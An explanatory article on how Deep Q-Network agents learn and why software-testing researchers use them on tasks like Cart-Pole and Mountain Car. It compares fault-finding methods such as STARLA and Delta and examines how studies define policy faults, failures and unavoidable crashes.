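# Deep Q-learning agents as test subjects for safety testing, and what their faults show about evaluating policies

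## How a Deep Q-Network learns and decides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a simple and widely studied kind of agent that learns its policy with a neural network. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2013 to play Atari video games, and small versions learn to balance a pole or land a simulated spacecraft.

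Researchers who build methods for finding faults in learned policies often try them on DQNs first. A pole-balancing policy can earn a high average score and still drop the pole from certain starting positions. These methods are meant to find those positions before anyone relies on the agent. How well they work depends on what the agent has learned and how it uses that to choose actions.

### States, actions and rewards

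Researchers in this field usually model a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A step from one state to the next is called a transition. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

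Cart-Pole is the task discussed most often below. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that moves along a frictionless track. *Cart Pole*, the specification in the open-source library Gymnasium, defines the state as four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and must choose one at every step. Each step, including the last, earns a reward of +1.

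An episode is one run from start to end. At the start, the environment draws each of the four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins almost upright and the cart almost still. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the number of steps reaches a cap. The cap is 500 in the current version and 200 in the older one, which matters when comparing papers because a score of 200 is perfect in the older version but mediocre in the current one. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* distinguishes termination, when something in the task such as a crash or a success ends the episode, from truncation, when the time cap ends it, as happens if the pole is still upright at step 500.

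The return is the total reward of an episode, which in Cart-Pole is the number of steps. While learning, agents use a discounted return, in which a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the value in DeepMind's Atari experiments, a 500-step episode of Cart-Pole has a discounted return of about 99.3 and a 200-step episode about 86.6, so surviving two and a half times as long adds only about 15 percent. An agent's Q-values are therefore on a different scale from the scores that papers report, and a Q-value near 99 does not indicate an error in an agent that scores 500.

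### Learning Q-values

A Q-value is an estimate of the discounted return an agent will receive if it takes a particular action in a particular state and acts well afterwards. The Q-function assigns a Q-value to every state-action pair. An agent with the exact Q-function of the best possible policy could solve the task by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Agents that learn Q-values and derive their policy from them are called value-based.

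Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, rests on a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. After each transition from state s to state s′, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of that condition as a target and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

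target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α (target − old Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size.

Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right and the agent's estimate for pushing right is 20. It pushes right, earns 1 point and reaches a state where its estimates are 22 for left and 24 for right. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 24 = 24.76. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from 20 to 20.48. Suppose instead that the push tips the pole past 12 degrees. No further reward can follow, so the target is just 1, and the estimate falls from 20 to 18.1. The lower estimate then feeds into the targets for the states that lead there, and over many episodes the estimates for earlier mistakes fall too.

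The target contains one of the agent's own estimates, a technique called bootstrapping. This lets the agent learn from single steps without waiting for an episode to end, but it also lets an error in one estimate spread to others.

### What the deep network adds

For a small board game, Q-values can be stored in a table with one entry per state and action. Cart-Pole's four state numbers vary continuously, so the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice, and a table would rarely hold a learned value for the current state. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, which means four inputs and two outputs for Cart-Pole. Some earlier designs also took the action as input and needed a separate pass through the network for each one. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues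 (2013) gave each action its own output so that a single pass would produce all the Q-values. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the Q-learning target.

Each adjustment to the network also changes the Q-values of other states, which lets the agent handle states it has never seen. This is also why researchers distrusted the combination of Q-learning and neural networks before 2013. Earlier work had shown that it could diverge, with its estimates growing without limit. DQN addresses this problem largely through how it handles data.

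The agent stores its recent transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it. DeepMind's Atari agents kept a million transitions and drew 32 at a time. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for using the buffer. Each transition can be used in many updates. Random sampling avoids training on runs of consecutive steps, which strongly resemble each other. The buffer also dampens a feedback loop in which a network that currently favours moving left gathers experience mostly from the left-hand side and then trains on little else. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the buffer was switched off.

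The second device is the target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the Q-values in the target and stays fixed between updates. Without it, each training step would shift the target that the main network is trained to match. The 2013 agent had no target network, but the version that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 had one and refreshed it every 10,000 steps.

During training the agent must also try actions that look inferior, or it would never discover that it had misjudged them. DQN therefore uses an ε-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the Atari experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Q-learning works despite these random actions because it is "off-policy", meaning that the target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whichever action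 the agent takes there.

The 2013 agent beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version used one architecture and one set of tuning parameters for all 49 games. It beat earlier methods on 43 of them, according to Kumaran and Hassabis. On more than half of the games, it exceeded 75 percent of a professional player's level.

### The finished agent

After training, the agent no longer needs random actions, so the usual practice is to set ε to zero. The agent then acts greedily, which means it computes its Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. It therefore always takes the same action in the same state. Only the ranking of the Q-values matters. If pushing right has a value of 24.0 and pushing left 23.9, the agent pushes right every time, just as it would if the gap were 20 points.

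When Mnih and colleagues measured Atari scores, they kept ε at 0.05, so the agent still chose a random action 5% of the time. They did this because a deterministic agent would repeat the same game every time if the game had a fixed start and no randomness. Safety researchers, by contrast, tend to assume a deterministic agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), which presents a fault-finding method called STARLA, makes this assumption on the grounds that randomised actions are unacceptable in many safety-critical settings.

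The physics of Cart-Pole involves no chance either, so the starting state determines the whole episode. An agent that drops the pole from one starting state will drop it again each time it starts there.

### Why Q-values run too high

Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to overstate the true value. Suppose both pushes are truly worth 20, and the network's estimates have independent random errors spread evenly between −3 and 3. Each estimate averages 20, but the larger of the two averages 21, because taking the maximum selects whichever estimate has the higher error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that for m equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −e and e, the average excess is e(m − 1)/(m + 1). With e = 3, the excess is 1 point for two actions, 1.5 for three and 1.8 for four. The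 paper also proves that overestimation requires neither independent errors nor any particular source of error. If the estimates for equally good actions average out to the true value but are not all exact, the highest must exceed that value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error.

Bootstrapping then passes the overestimation back to preceding states. In practice, the overestimation differs between states and actions, so an inferior action can end up with the highest Q-value. If every Q-value rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change and the overestimation would do no harm.

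Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its policies actually earned, and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. The agent still played Pong optimally with slightly inflated values, but on Asterix and Wizard of Wor its estimates climbed steeply while its scores dropped. The 2013 paper tracked the average predicted Q-value during training because it rose more smoothly than the noisy score, but that average can rise smoothly even as the policy gets worse.

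Their remedy, Double DQN, separates choosing an action from valuing it. The main network selects the best action in the next state, and the target network supplies that action's value. Suppose the main network estimates 24 for left and 26 for right, while the target network estimates 25 and 23. Ordinary DQN uses the target network's maximum, 25, giving a target of 25.75. Double DQN uses the target network's value for right, 23, because the main network rates right higher, giving a target of 23.77. An action now gets an inflated target only if both networks overestimate its value.

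Across the 49 games, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 percent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's score. The gain was uneven, and the score on Centipede fell from 63 to 21 percent. Some bias also remained. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) notes that the target network is an older copy of the main network and so shares many of its errors. The paper instead trains two Q-functions, each used to evaluate the actions the other selects. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. Q-values from a DQN or a Double DQN are likely to be somewhat too high.

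A dueling network estimates how good a state is and how much better or worse each action is within it, then adds the two to get the Q-values. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists it among DQN's successors. Papers on testing do not always treat these variants as separate kinds of agent. For example, the "Deep-Q-Learning agents" of Zolfagharian and colleagues used both Double Q-learning and a dueling network.

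### The other standard tasks

Three more small tasks recur in the testing literature. In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is weaker than gravity on the steeper slopes, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Gymnasium's version has two state variables (position and velocity) and three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right, or neither). The reward is −1 per step and episodes are capped at 200 steps, so a return of −200 usually means the car never reached the flag.

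Acrobot is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed point, with a motor only at the joint between the links. At each step, the agent applies torque in one direction or the other, or applies none. In Gymnasium's version, it loses a point per step until the free end swings above a set height or 500 steps have passed.

Lunar Lander is the most complex of the group, with eight state variables and four actions: fire the main engine, fire either side engine, or do nothing. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the reward depends on the lander's closeness to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact and engine use. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode counts as solved at 200 points.

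### Value-based and policy-gradient agents

All four tasks offer a short list of actions, which suits a DQN because it has to compare every action's Q-value to choose one. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, don't need that comparison because the network outputs the policy itself, typically as probabilities (push right with probability 0.7, say). Training raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. This approach extends easily to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, where a maximum over all possible actions is hard to compute. REINFORCE is the classic policy-gradient method. Actor-critic methods such as PPO and SAC also learn a value estimate, the critic, but they use it to guide training, and a separate policy, the actor, chooses the actions. A DQN has no separate policy, so the Q-values that a tester can read from the network are the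 ones that determine the agent's actions.

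## Why testers choose these agents

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested agents on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car because the tasks are open source, are widely used as benchmarks, contain a large number of distinct states, and run fast enough for large experiments. These reasons all concern the tasks rather than Q-learning. They don't include the readability of Q-values, which seems an obvious reason to test a DQN. The study relied on two case studies because its experiments took a lot of resources to run and there was a "lack of publicly available, realistic RL agents".

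Many of the reasons for choosing DQNs are reasons for choosing small tasks, and on several points a different kind of agent trained on the same task would work just as well.

### Cheap episodes

A policy that fails once in a thousand episodes will pass most short tests, so testers need to run many episodes. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed random testing on a desktop computer without a graphics card. Finding the first failure on Cart-Pole took an average of 491.5 episodes and 15.2 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds per episode. An episode on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, took about ten times as long. In some simulators, checking a single test can take tens of seconds, according to *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Running 100,000 episodes would take under an hour at Cart-Pole's speed, but five weeks at 30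 seconds each.

A fast agent also lets testers run more episodes and so estimate its failure rate more precisely. Lin and colleagues ran 100,000 random episodes on each of their main agents and counted 226 failures on Cart-Pole, a rate of about 0.23 percent with little uncertainty. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran 1,000 random episodes per agent. They report a failure rate of 1.1 percent for their Mountain Car DQN, which would mean about 11 failures in 1,000 episodes and is compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.6 to 2 percent.

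Small states also reduce the computation that testing requires. MDPFuzz is a fuzzing method, meaning that it repeatedly makes small changes to earlier test cases and keeps the promising ones. It also measures how unfamiliar each new run is. On Humanoid, where states are large, this measurement took Lin and colleagues about 553 seconds per test case. Preparing 2,000 cases for testing would have taken more than 12 days, so they turned the measurement off.

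Fast episodes weaken the case for using a method more complex than random testing. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might beat their method in simple environments with fast simulation, because it can run many more episodes. They compared the two on an equal number of executed episodes, which treats each episode as if it took substantial computation, although a Cart-Pole episode takes little.

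### Standard tasks and their variants

Lin and colleagues list the environments that more than two testing studies have used, with counts from *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026), a review of 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. Cart-Pole was used in 12 studies (about a quarter), Mountain Car in 8 and Lunar Lander in 7. Bipedal Walker, another walking robot, and the driving simulator CARLA were used in 4 each. Frozen Lake, Taxi, Super Mario and a navigation task for several agents were used in 3 each. Because these are counts of environments, we can't tell from them how many of the agents were DQNs.

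Results on Cart-Pole are not always comparable between papers, because the name often covers different versions of the task. Zolfagharian and colleagues used the older 200-step version. Lin and colleagues used the 500-step version, as did He, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from the Test*. That paper presents Delta, a method that looks for both failures and needlessly low returns. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which calls the task perhaps the "Hello World" of reinforcement learning, used 1,000 steps and let the pole tilt up to 15 degrees. Lin and colleagues also made episodes harder by starting the cart up to 0.9 units from the centre, compared with up to 0.05 in Gymnasium.

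Researchers disagree even about which Mountain Car tests are valid. Kang and colleagues varied only the car's starting position, to avoid tests they considered invalid, such as a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. Lin and colleagues treat almost exactly that start as the hardest valid one, and report verifying that an agent can solve it. Comparing failure counts between the two papers is therefore of little use.

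Standard tasks also come with standard rewards, which nobody wrote with safety in mind. In Cart-Pole, the agent stops earning points whether it drops the pole or drives off the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues treated only driving off the track as a safety violation but kept the usual reward, and about a third of their randomly started episodes ended in that violation. The reward gives the agent some reason to stay on the track, since leaving at step 124 means missing out on 76 possible points, so their claim that it does not help to prevent the violation is slightly too strong. But it penalizes leaving the track no more than dropping the pole. The researchers expect far fewer such faults in real applications, where designers could add a heavy penalty.

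### Few actions and exact replay

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, a tester can fairly easily cut episodes apart, join the pieces and change single steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues restricted their method to discrete actions partly for this reason and partly because the restriction leaves fewer possible episodes to search.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. One of the test suites tries every possible sequence of k actions just before a dangerous point. With n actions, that makes n to the power k test cases per dangerous point. For sequences of three actions, Cart-Pole's two actions would give 8 cases and Lunar Lander's four would give 64. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a tester would first have to divide the range into steps and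 might miss a failure between them. The advantage of having a few separate actions comes from the task, though, since a PPO agent on Cart-Pole chooses between the same two pushes as a DQN.

A greedy policy also makes failures repeatable if the environment is deterministic or the tester fixes its random seed. The tester can rerun a failure to study it, and again after a repair to see whether the repair worked.

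Testing takes more runs when the game or the agent is partly random. Tappler and colleagues treated both as partly random and ran every safety test ten times. They also give log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) as the number of repetitions needed to observe an outcome of probability p with confidence c. For an outcome with a 10 percent chance and a confidence of 90 percent, that is 22 repetitions.

Exact replay is also possible with agents other than DQNs. Lin and colleagues got repeatable runs from PPO and other agents by running all their tests under one fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. However, each test then covers only one sequence of random draws. If the environment is random, a starting state that passes under one seed may fail under another.

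### Visible Q-values

For a tester, the DQN's only advantage over many other agents is that it estimates a value for each action. A tester can group two states together if the network gives each action about the same value in both. If values are sorted into bands one point wide, a state with values of 24.3 for left and 23.6 for right falls into the same group as one with 24.8 and 23.1, even if the cart is in a different place. A small gap between the top two values can also mark an uncertain choice, because a slight change in the state might be enough to flip the action. STARLA, the method of Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses both ideas to guide its search.

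One weakness is that the values are estimates, and DQNs overestimate the values of some actions more than others. A wide gap between values may therefore reflect a large error in a state where the agent is choosing badly.

A second reason is that a method built on Q-values needs an agent that computes them. PPO's critic estimates one value for the state as a whole. SAC's critic does value actions, but when actions are continuous there is no short list of them to compare. Monitoring can depend on Q-values too. The thesis *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* covers both STARLA and a companion tool, SMARLA, which predicts safety violations from an agent's Q-values as it runs.

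Researchers disagree on how much access this involves. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe STARLA as needing training data but no access to the agent's internals. Lin and colleagues classify it as "white-box", meaning that it does need such access, and note that it uses the agent's Q-values. Their label seems better for a tester who receives a finished agent from another company, since the tester can't see the Q-values of the alternatives if the agent returns only its chosen action. Delta avoids the problem by recording only states, actions and rewards.

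### Ready-made agents

Zolfagharian and colleagues took their DQN from the public library Stable Baselines, and He and colleagues took theirs from d3rlpy, another public library. Tappler and colleagues used a Double DQN from a public programming tutorial. Training it still took several days on a dedicated computer cluster, whereas preparing the tests took minutes to hours on a laptop. Training is much quicker on Cart-Pole. In *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a DQN first kept the pole up for a full 1,000-step episode after 80 episodes of training, compared with 300 for an actor-critic agent.

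An agent that completes one full-length episode isn't necessarily reliable, though, and quick training can leave testers with a poor one. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained their Cart-Pole agent for 50,000 steps, and it averaged 124 points out of 200. Failures in such an agent are easy to find. Kang and colleagues chose agents with low failure rates because an agent that fails often can hide the differences between testing methods. Testers who use DQNs don't have to keep training short. The Double DQN that He and colleagues tested on Cart-Pole averaged 495.7 points out of 500 and succeeded in 97 of 100 episodes.

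Default settings can also distort comparisons between algorithms. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing agents under deliberate interference, trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents with the defaults of Stable-Baselines3. On Lunar Lander, where a reward of 200 counts as solving the task, the DQN agent's best reward was 273.4 and the PPO agent's was only 122.5. If the PPO agent then performs worse under interference, the cause may be its weak training rather than the algorithm.

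### Which agents recent studies test

Testers still use DQN variants in 2026, mostly on the small tasks and alongside other agents. In the table below, TQC stands for Truncated Quantile Critics, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. DSAC-T is a refinement of SAC, and QR-DQN is a DQN variant that estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average.

| Study | DQN variants | Other agents |
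|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues (2022) | Double DQN on Super Mario Bros. | None |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues (2022) | Double DQN with a dueling network on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car | None |
| He and colleagues (2026) | Double DQN on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot | SAC on two walking and hopping robots |
| Kang and colleagues (2026) | DQN on Mountain Car | TQC on Bipedal Walker, PPO on CARLA |
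| Lin and colleagues (2026) | QR-DQN on Cart-Pole, only for mapping where failures lie | PPO on Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, TQC on Mountain Car, DSAC-T on Humanoid |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | None | TQC on Humanoid, plus parking and self-driving agents |

The shortage of realistic public agents that Zolfagharian and colleagues described in 2022 is now a weaker reason for testing simple ones. Lionel Briand co-wrote both the STARLA paper and *DreamTest*, but the two papers use very different tasks. The parking agent in *DreamTest* faces test cases described by 24 numbers, which cover details such as the target space and which other spaces are occupied. The data came from published benchmarks. The PPO driving agent that Kang and colleagues tested also already existed, and it has 1.5 million adjustable weights, compared with 134,000 in their Mountain Car DQN.

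### Informative or convenient?

Testers can learn things from small tasks that they cannot learn from larger ones. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that also uses three harder tasks, recommends Cart-Pole for checking that an implementation is correct. More importantly, a tester can come close to knowing where an agent's failures actually lie. Lin and colleagues mapped failures across the possible starts of Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. They did not attempt this for Humanoid, whose starts have 47 dimensions. Testing every combination of just two values per dimension would take about 140 trillion episodes.

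Small tasks also make it easier to establish that a failure is the agent's fault. Lin and colleagues supplied separate agents to verify that the starting states that led to failure on those three tasks were solvable. In CARLA, where 66 numbers describe a test case, Kang and colleagues judged it impractical to check every case directly, so they counted a failure only when a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start.

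These are good reasons to use Cart-Pole, but they apply equally to a PPO agent trained on it. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) used PPO on Cart-Pole and SAC on Mountain Car, with small networks that had only two hidden layers.

The evidence suggests that testers chose the DQN itself more out of convenience and habit. For example, He and colleagues chose environments that earlier testing papers had used widely, then used Double DQN for discrete actions and SAC for continuous ones. Kang and colleagues included wide use in earlier fuzzing papers among their selection criteria, and took their Mountain Car set-up, including the DQN, from previous work. They also call for realistic scenarios in place of "simplified toy environments", and Sunba and colleagues list reliance on simple tasks among the field's main problems. DQN's age probably helped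 too. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, describe it as the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm, so it probably appeared in tutorials and libraries earlier than its alternatives.

Choosing a DQN is better justified when it represents value-based agents in a comparison, as in *RoAd-RL*, where PPO and SAC represent two other families. A method like STARLA, which uses Q-values, requires some kind of value-based agent.

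## What counts as a fault in a policy

A tester who sees a DQN drop the pole has to work out whether the training code contains a mistake, correct code produced a poor policy, or the episode began in a position from which no agent could have kept the pole up. Testing papers use "fault", "bug" and "failure" for several of these situations, so two papers can count different things on the same task.

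### Code, policy, episode and observation

A defect in the training code is an ordinary programming mistake. For example, the Q-learning target should leave out the discounted value of the next state once the pole has dropped. If a programmer includes that value by mistake, the agent never learns how much reward it loses by dropping the pole.

A policy fault is a defect in what the agent has learned. Zolfagharian and colleagues define it as a problem in the policy that may lead the agent to fail when it runs. Correct code can still produce a faulty policy if training was too short or rarely reached certain states, so they argue that repairing the code does not prevent failures.

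A failure is an observed episode in which the agent breaks a stated requirement. A fault may never cause a failure. For example, if a DQN pushes the wrong way whenever the cart is near the right-hand edge, testing will reveal the fault only if an episode takes the cart there. A failure also doesn't always indicate a fault, because in a random environment an agent can choose the best available action at every step and still fail by chance.

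Tampering with an agent's observations can also make it fail. Suppose the pole leans right, but an attacker alters the reading to show it leaning left. The agent pushes left, which would be correct if the reading were true, and the pole falls. This shows that the policy can't cope with false observations, not that it acts wrongly on true ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues set such attacks aside because they lead to unrealistic states and test robustness rather than functional safety.

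Their own method, STARLA, comes close to this line. It builds candidate episodes partly by joining pieces of earlier ones, then replays them to check that the agent behaves that way. If the agent picks an unexpected action during the replay, STARLA feeds it the state from the candidate episode in place of the true one. The researchers defend this by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the two states are very similar. The cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94 percent of these cases on Cart-Pole and 99 percent on Mountain Car.

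That is weak evidence of similarity. Cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, and a threshold of 0.25 allows an angle of about 41 degrees. In Mountain Car, positions are much larger numbers than velocities, so almost any two states with positions on the same side of zero count as similar. Without rescaling, a car at −0.3 moving right at 0.05 and a car at −1.1 moving left at the same speed have a cosine distance of only about 0.02. Some of STARLA's failures may therefore depend on a false observation.

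### Unsafe states and low returns

STARLA's formal definitions start from single states. A faulty state is one in which a stated requirement does not hold, whatever reward the agent has collected by then. An episode that contains a faulty state has a functional fault. An episode has a reward fault if its return is no higher than a threshold τ (tau) that the tester sets in advance:

return ≤ τ

Zolfagharian and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car on a highway. The car gains a point for each step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below, and it must not hit anything. With τ = 100, a car that drives at 25 miles per hour throughout has a reward fault but no functional fault, while one that drives fast and then crashes has a functional fault but may still earn a high return.

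An agent can get more reward by being unsafe. If the reward depends on arrival time, for example, a car that ignores stop signs gets more because it arrives sooner. A penalty for unsafe actions doesn't always fix this, because the return may still be acceptable after the penalty. Zolfagharian and colleagues searched only for functional faults, which they consider more critical.

The meaning of "fault" shifts a little in this literature, from a problem in the policy to a property of an episode. A single defect can make thousands of episodes fail, and the "faults" counted are usually failing episodes or starting states.

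### Earning less than another agent

A fixed threshold for the return is hard to choose well. In Mountain Car, a return of −150 may be poor from one starting position and the best possible from another. Delta, the method of He and colleagues, replaces the threshold with a second agent, the challenger, which starts from the same state as the agent under test. The agent has an optimality fault at that start if

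R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

where R is the return and δ (delta) is a margin of zero or more.

Training the challenger requires no episodes beyond those of ordinary safety testing. Delta first spends two hours looking for safety failures with CureFuzz, a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar states, and records everything the agent does. It then trains the challenger on those records alone, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning. He and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

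- Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions.
- BCQ restricts the challenger to actions similar to those in the records.
- CQL learns deliberately low Q-values for actions that the records rarely contain, which counters the overestimation that DQNs suffer from.

A challenger trained on the agent's own records can beat it because the records include failures as well as successes, and the challenger can combine good stretches of different episodes. It also only has to win from some starting states. In a second two-hour phase, Delta makes small changes to starting states, runs both agents from each, and reports the cases where the challenger gets more reward. BCQ challengers exposed the most optimality faults on all five tasks, even though CQL challengers had the highest average returns of the three challenger types on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot.

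In a deterministic environment, a higher return from the same start proves that a better sequence of actions existed, so He and colleagues describe their counts as a sound but incomplete lower bound. But the faults may be tiny, because every experiment set the margin δ to 0, which counts any improvement in return as a fault. On Mountain Car, the agent averaged −129.8 and the BCQ challengers −128.2, a difference of less than two steps. Even behaviour cloning, which only tries to imitate the agent, found about 1,243 optimality faults per run there. An imperfect copy will sometimes reach the flag a step sooner by luck, and few developers would call that a bug in the original. A larger margin would exclude such cases.

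The number of faults depends just as much on what is counted. With BCQ, Delta reported about 3,752 optimality faults per run on Mountain Car, counted by starting state. When He and colleagues divided the starting states into a grid, the faults fell into about 58 cells. When they grouped the agent's runs by similarity, they found only three or four patterns of behaviour.

They also treat a challenger's failure to win as confirmation that the agent is near-optimal. This doesn't fit well with their warning that a challenger may be poorly trained in regions that safety testing neglected. If both agents learned from the same narrow experience, the challenger can fail to win because it shares the agent's weakness.

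For random environments, Delta runs each agent five times per start and applies a one-sided statistical test at the 5 percent level. Two equally good agents would trigger a false report at nearly 5 percent of starts. Some of the roughly 88 optimality faults that He and colleagues found on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with random wind may be false reports.

### The same episode under different rules

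Someone has to write down the requirements before any of these definitions can be applied. In Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues count only leaving the track as a functional fault. They regard a falling pole as normal behaviour because it does no damage, whereas running off the track could. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) re-implemented the fuzzer MDPFuzz in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and counted both events as failures. Lin and colleagues, whose method is Prior Random Testing, also count both, as do He and colleagues in Delta's safety phase.

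Zolfagharian et al. changed the Mountain Car task so that crossing the left border ends the episode with the lowest reward. They count this as a functional fault, but they do not count running out of time as one. Lin et al. and He et al. count a failure when the car does not reach the flag within 200 steps, and they have no rule about the left border.

The table applies each rule to three invented episodes. It assumes a cap of 200 steps on both tasks and reward thresholds of 100 for Cart-Pole and −150 for Mountain Car, with δ = 0.

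| Invented episode | STARLA: functional fault | STARLA: reward fault | Failure in the other studies | Delta: optimality fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole: the pole falls at step 40, near the centre. The challenger lasts 200 steps. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cart-Pole: the cart leaves the track at step 190 with the pole upright. So does the challenger. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mountain Car: the car stays in the valley for 200 steps. So does the challenger's. | No | Yes | Yes | No |

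A car that crosses the left border on its run-up and would have gone on to reach the flag counts as faulty only under STARLA's rules. Any good strategy for this task includes rolling up the left hill, so the changed version penalises an agent for going too far up it.

STARLA's Cart-Pole rule is defensible for a real cart that could damage something. But the task is to balance the pole, and the rule makes a weak agent look better than it is. STARLA's test agent averaged 124 steps out of a maximum of 200, so at least 38 percent of its episodes must have ended early, and all of those would be failures under the broader rule.

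Safety faults and performance faults also overlap. He and colleagues count an Acrobot episode as a safety failure if its return drops below −100, which is a reward fault in STARLA's terms. Missing the flag in Mountain Car isn't really dangerous either. In Cart-Pole, an agent can earn less than the challenger only if it drops the pole or leaves the track, so every optimality fault there is also a safety failure under Delta's own rule.

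### Failures that no agent could avoid

None of these rules for failure depends on whether the agent could have done better. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Debugging a Policy* that an unavoidable failure is not the policy's fault, so they count a situation as a bug only if another policy does better in it.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, express this idea in probabilities. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug in π if

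P(π, s) > P\*(s)

When a driving agent crashes in 30 percent of runs from some state, that state is a bug if the best possible driver would crash in 10 percent, but not if the best possible driver would also crash in 30 percent.

The number of faults found in a policy can depend heavily on whether unavoidable failures count. Eniser and colleagues tested a PPO agent on Lunar Lander that averaged 175 points out of a possible 200 in their version. They searched for safe landings from the test states in which the agent had crashed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Counting every crash as a fault would have at least doubled the total. Many of their test states came from random sequences of actions, which can make a crash unavoidable before the test begins.

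Lin and colleagues deal with the problem by counting a test case as valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it. They check this with separate "oracle agents" for Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. If the oracle agent passes from a start where the tested agent failed, a solution exists and the tested agent missed it. The oracle agent doesn't have to be better in general. If it fails too, the test case may still be valid, because a third agent might succeed.

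They also report solving the most difficult starts in each task and infer that all failures come from wrong actions. This inference requires knowing which starts are the most difficult. For Mountain Car, they chose a car at rest at position −0.5, but their agent's failures clustered around −0.3. For Humanoid, they chose starts with all 47 numbers at an extreme, and there are far too many of those to try them all.

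Unavoidable failures still matter to anyone who plans to use the agent, because they show which situations the agent must never enter. Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on where in the episode the test began. A lander that is falling too fast to save at step 80 may have been easy to save at step 50, and the same policy may have chosen the actions in between.

### Comparing a policy with itself

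In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides if a test has passed. An oracle that detects a fallen pole is easy to write, but one that detects an avoidable fall is much harder, because the tester has to know what the best policy would have achieved. A tester who already had the best policy would have little reason to test a worse one. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) notes that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning. This is an example of the oracle problem, in which nobody can specify the correct result exactly.

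Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how two results relate. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If the program returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1. A tester who sees 120 for 5 and 700 for 6 knows that something is wrong without knowing either correct answer. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, stresses that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a program that returned 0 for every number would satisfy the factorial relation.

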